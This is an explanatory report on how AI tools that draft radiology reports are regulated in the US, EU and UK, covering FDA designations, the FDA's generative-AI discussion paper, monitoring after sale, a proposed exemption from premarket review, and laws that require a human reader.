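The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most went through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. As of early December 2026, no product that writes a whole radiology report from images appears to have FDA authorisation.

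Three such products have breakthrough designation, which gives the maker closer contact with the FDA and priority in review but no permission to sell.

| Product | Company | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of Radiology Partners | March 2026 |
| First Read | Aidoc | June 2026 |
| Draft reporting software | Harrison.ai | November 2026 |

A breakthrough designation can be narrower than the product. Aidoc is developing First Read to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The product's designation applies to the detection and description of four life-threatening findings (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). If the FDA later authorises a product for a few findings, a hospital will need to know whether the authorisation covers the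 rest of the draft report.

*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, reports a pilot study in which the company measured a 49% cut in reporting time when readers saw a draft, more than three times the saving at Northwestern. It also reports that the drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist reading alone had missed, across 14 types of finding. This figure does not count findings that the radiologist saw and the drafts missed, or findings that the drafts invented. The company describes the software as investigational and not cleared, and says that 16% of all breakthrough devices have reached the market.

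Hospitals can still encounter these products. Palmer reported in June that practices were already using them in research studies approved by ethics boards, and that Hartford HealthCare planned a trial of First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units. A hospital in such a study should follow the study protocol and can't treat the product as an ordinary purchase when the study ends.

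The existing route is much easier for a narrower product. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) to detect and mark suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). A reviewer can compare each mark with a reference answer, but a draft report also states location, severity and change over time, and it can mention thousands of different findings. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing each finding would be infeasible.

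### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published its ideas for generative products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026. The agency states on the paper's web page that it "does not represent draft or final guidance". The paper proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

Binding policy could be far off. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, the agency set policy through individual decisions. The first authorisation of a report generator could also set policy, because later manufacturers would use it as a model.

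The FDA would judge a function's risk by what the function does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Functions fall into four levels: information that doesn't direct the user, information that points to an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The consequences range from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that advises device makers, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although both are only information.

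The placements below apply that framework to draft reports. They are an interpretation, and the FDA could reach a different one.

| Use of the draft | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads the film and edits draft findings | Mostly non-directive information | Severe for findings such as a pneumothorax |
| The draft also recommends a CT scan or a chest drain | Information that points to an action | Severe |
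| An emergency doctor acts on the draft before a radiologist reads the film | Information that points to an action | Severe, with less chance of correction |
| Software issues the report and no radiologist reads the film | Close to autonomous action | Severe |

The same model can therefore carry different risks in different workflows. The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. By the same reasoning, labeling a draft "for radiologist review" shouldn't either if emergency doctors routinely act on the text. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA also asks how to treat tools for generalists rather than specialists. That question applies directly to the use of drafts in emergency departments.

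The college's 2025 letter reaches a similar result more simply. It puts drafts that a qualified physician reviews in a medium-risk tier, and output that reaches patient care with little or no such review in the highest tier. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't connect its grid to the existing device classes or set the evidence required for each part, so a manufacturer can't yet tell from the paper what it would have to prove about a product that drafts reports.

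**Testing competence.** The FDA compares its approach before authorisation to the way medicine trains and examines doctors. A report generator can't be tested on every possible film, just as a doctor isn't tested on every possible case. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are large standard tests outside patient care, on the finished product as the hospital will use it, not just on the model inside.

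The paper lists ten elements to test, in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and the conduct of AI agents. Several cover known weaknesses of draft reports, including false confidence, measurements and whether repeated runs give the same answer. Others cover differences between patient groups and automation bias. The maker would choose among them according to the product's purpose and risk.

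Benchmarks can't show what happens in a working department, so the FDA adds five forms of clinical confirmation. They increase in rigour and in how much they expose patients to the product, and the FDA wouldn't ask every maker for a prospective study.

| Form | What it could mean for draft reports |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The maker runs the product on past films |
| Shadow deployment | The product runs hidden on live cases |
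| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors talk to the product, which has little use for image reports |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge drafts of real cases, with or without knowing their source |
| Prospective study | Radiologists use drafts in care, sometimes with random assignment |

For open-ended output, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters for report drafting. MAIRA-X's drafts, for example, had more critical errors than the original reports, so they would do worse than ordinary practice if judged alone. A maker might argue that radiologists correct drafts before signing, which only a study of signed reports can test. Having clinicians judge the drafts is therefore not enough by itself.

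Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation checks that makers already carry out. Lenz also sees a missing first step, because the paper doesn't explain how a maker should set the requirements for testing variable output. For a draft report, setting requirements means deciding in advance which omissions count and how many the maker will accept.

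The paper describes three methods for monitoring a model after sale. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks periodically and after a change to the model, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises in advance, would list the changes the maker may introduce without a new application.

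The FDA also considers letting software do some of this work. A language model could evaluate outputs if it met the same standards of independence as a human expert. To evaluate draft reports, it would need the image as well as the text.

### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might authorise a product with less certainty about its benefits and risks if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice.

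Innolitics argues most strongly for the change. A study before sale tests one version on one population, and the maker has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring after sale covers later versions and other hospitals, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies bring such products to market, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it has lobbied for this change since 2024.

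The argument is strongest for rare findings. A prospective study would need about 178,000 consecutive films to include 60 urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces at Northwestern's rate. A product in use at many hospitals could process that many films within months. Sets of past films enriched with rare findings can provide some of the evidence before sale, but they can't show how radiologists respond to the drafts.

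Patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If a product drafts 100,000 reports a month and raises the share of signed reports with a critical error from 1.2% to 2.2%, each month of delay in detecting the increase means 1,000 more signed reports with such an error. Drift monitoring wouldn't detect the increase if it was present from the first day.

In its 2025 letter, the American College of Radiology (ACR) argued that testing the software alone, with a clear description of who may use it, should be enough before sale if local validation and monitoring follow. It also asked the FDA to track differences between drafts and approved reports. In February 2026, however, the ACR relayed its members' concern that lighter review would shift the work of assuring safety to hospitals without paying them for it. Large centres might cope, but most practices would have to trust the manufacturer.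 The ACR later said it was preparing a response to the discussion paper.

Hospitals have been more favourable. The American Hospital Association, commenting on AI devices generally, suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position consistent with either side of this dispute.

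Industry groups want flexibility but are wary of new duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the idea of a two-axis grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around categories instead of reducing risk. For example, a company that makes report-drafting software could delete "recommend CT" from its drafts to move the product into a less directive category, but a missed tumour would be just as dangerous. The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid, and objects to using the grid as an unofficial classification system.

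The FDA's 2025 request for advice on monitoring AI devices drew conflicting responses. According to MedTech Dive, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted makers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade association AdvaMed and others considered existing controls sufficient. If makers get lighter review before sale and no new duties afterwards, patients face more uncertainty without any added protection.

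The FDA also might not carry out the exchange. Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already allows evidence collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The new monitoring duties may also require new legal powers. The FDA is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent, so the results may have little relevance to radiology.

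A reasonable compromise is to leave only the rarest failures to monitoring. A maker can measure the ordinary rates of omissions and critical errors before sale, because that takes thousands of reports, not hundreds of thousands. Monitoring could cover rare failures and changes over time, with independent re-reading of films and a limit at which the maker has to withdraw the product. Without those conditions, monitoring would rely on hospitals to find errors that their own reviewers have already missed.

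### A petition to skip premarket review

A separate proposal would remove FDA review for some radiology AI. In October 2025 a manufacturer asked the FDA to drop the 510(k) notification requirement for certain products that detect, diagnose or prioritise abnormalities. A company would qualify if it already had at least one clearance for a similar type of product, but the rule would be stricter for tools that prioritise urgent cases.

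The maker would still need a quality system and would have to meet extra conditions, including a monitoring plan, results that the hospital can export, instructions inside the software, and sale only to sites with a training programme for that product. Users would need to be able to interpret the images without the software.

Radiologists who advised the American College of Radiology doubted that one clearance proves a company can build a different product safely. They also feared that many products could arrive at once, some under the wrong product code. If the FDA granted the exemption, the college wanted public summaries of each product's performance, mandatory participation in an independent national registry, and no automatic extension to newer types of AI. It also noted that permanent US billing codes require FDA clearance where the law calls for it, so an exemption could complicate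 payment.

The FDA's decision on the exemption was due around late April 2026. Granting it would amend the device classification rules directly, so readers can confirm the outcome in the current text of those rules. DeepHealth's clearance in September suggests that makers were still using the 510(k) route for this type of product, but it doesn't show whether the FDA granted the exemption, because using the exemption would be optional.

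The petition doesn't cover report generators, but it could still affect draft reports, because an exempt detector could supply findings to a text tool that isn't a device. Both companies could then follow the rules without the FDA having reviewed either product before sale. A hospital that buys both should test them together as one image-to-report system.

### European Union

EU device law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally at least Class IIa, and it moves to Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the maker can apply the CE mark.

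Software that only stores, sends or retrieves information falls outside the EU definition of a medical device. A language model that rewrites findings does more than that, so its status depends on whether the maker intends it for a medical purpose. A European hospital shouldn't assume that a text tool is exempt from EU device law because it is outside FDA review in the United States.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. These duties will apply to such devices from August 2028, after a postponement that also affected incident reporting. The maker will have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it.

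The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. A hospital in that role will have to:

- follow the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the maker if it presents a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
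- tell affected staff before using the system at work

Some controls for a drafting system need more than six months of logs. A before-and-after audit can take longer than that, and an investigator may need the original draft years after a missed cancer.

Human oversight must be effective and in proportion to the risk, but the duty doesn't require someone to read every report. Oversight could include staff who monitor an autonomous system and can switch it off. Vara's certificate for autonomous reporting of normal mammograms covers 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). But device certification doesn't replace national rules on screening or radiation, which may still require a human reader.

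Older products may also stay outside the new duties for a time, because the AI Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market only after their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys a drafting product before August 2028 can write the same duties into its contract rather than rely on that date.

### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software that its maker intends for diagnosis, including software that writes findings from images. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Makers must register their devices with the MHRA, so a hospital can ask for the registration and compare the registered intended purpose with the planned use.

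It is less clear whether text tools are medical devices. The MHRA's exclusion for some voice tools doesn't settle the question for an impression generator, which selects findings and may suggest a diagnosis. Philips used the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme that explores how device rules should apply to new kinds of AI, to test software that writes the summary of a radiology report. The test shows why a hospital should ask the maker to justify its tool's classification in writing, though it doesn't mean that every such tool is a device.

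The National Commission's recommendations haven't yet changed these rules, although the government has accepted them.

England also has safety standards for health software that apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. DCB0160 requires a hospital to keep a record of hazards and have a trained clinician approve the safety case. An English NHS hospital therefore needs a documented risk assessment for a restructuring tool that could delete the word "no" from a report, even if the MHRA doesn't regulate the tool.

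### Laws that require a human reader

Even where device law would allow an autonomous report, other rules can prevent it. Some require a person to interpret the image, while others require only that a person review the text.

| Rule | Requirement | Does someone have to interpret the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare conditions for US hospitals | The radiologist or other practitioner signs reports of their own interpretations | Yes, in effect |
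| Medicare payment for a physician's interpretation | The physician provides the service personally | Yes |
| US mammography rules | A qualified physician interprets the mammogram, and the report names that physician | Yes |
| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner reviews records created with AI and tells patients about its diagnostic use | Not explicitly |
| California AB 3030 | AI-written clinical messages to patients carry a notice unless a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews them | No |
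| EU radiation-protection law | A practitioner takes clinical responsibility, including for evaluating the result | A human remains responsible, with details in national law |
| UK radiation rules | The employer ensures that a person it has authorised records a clinical evaluation | Yes, in effect |

Under Medicare's rule for trainees, a supervising physician who only countersigns a resident's interpretation can't bill for it. The physician must personally review the image and the resident's interpretation, then agree with it or edit it. The rule doesn't mention AI drafts, but by the same reasoning, a radiologist who signs one without opening the image would have a weak claim to have interpreted it. Billing for that interpretation could also expose the practice to a fraud case.

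Texas SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their licence if they review the AI-created records to the standard set by the state medical board. It also requires disclosure to patients, which a hospital can provide in a plain notice. Practitioners who only proofread a draft before signing it risk failing the review requirement.

California AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health providers that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients to disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt. The exemption covers a report that a radiologist has read and reviewed, but an automatic plain-language summary of that report in the patient's online record needs the notice unless a licensed or certified provider reviews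 the summary too.

The exemption makes sense if the aim is to tell patients when no human has checked a message. It doesn't satisfy patients who want to know about any use of AI in their care, a wish MedTech Dive reported from the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting. A hospital can tell patients it uses AI drafts even where the law doesn't require it.

The radiation rules cover X-rays, CT and mammography but not MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. Whether a human must read MRI and ultrasound scans depends on other rules, such as professional standards, payment terms and the product's intended use.

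### Who oversees the rest

In the United States, no regulator routinely tests text tools that fall outside medical-device law, so hospitals rely on their contracts, their own tests and voluntary accreditation guidance. In the EU, new product-liability rules will give injured patients another route to compensation. The rules treat software as a product, whether or not it is a medical device, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability may encourage makers to be careful, but patients can seek compensation only after they have been harmed and have discovered that the software contributed.

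Models that hospitals build themselves may be exempt from some device requirements. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from 510(k) notification when they make devices solely for use in their own practice, but it is unclear how far this extends to a model that serves a whole hospital system. EU law lets a health institution make and use its own device without a CE mark only if the device meets the general safety requirements, no equivalent product on the market can meet the patients' needs, and the institution doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. In both cases, the people who built the model may also be the main source of evidence about its safety.

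Hospitals face weaker oversight than device makers. The FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, and members of its advisory committee disagreed in 2024 about whether the agency, the makers or the health systems should be responsible for generative devices, according to RAPS. The FDA can ask a maker for the error rate of its drafts, but that rate doesn't measure how many errors each hospital's reviewers miss.

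Hospital inspectors can check for signatures, policies and qualified staff. In England, the Care Quality Commission also enforces the radiation rules. None of these checks requires a hospital to re-read a random sample of films and calculate its residual error rate. The AI Act's monitoring duty will come closest to requiring this in 2028, but it sets no sample size or error limit for draft reports. A hospital can therefore use an authorised product, keep complete logs and have a radiologist sign every report without any outside body checking how many reports are wrong.
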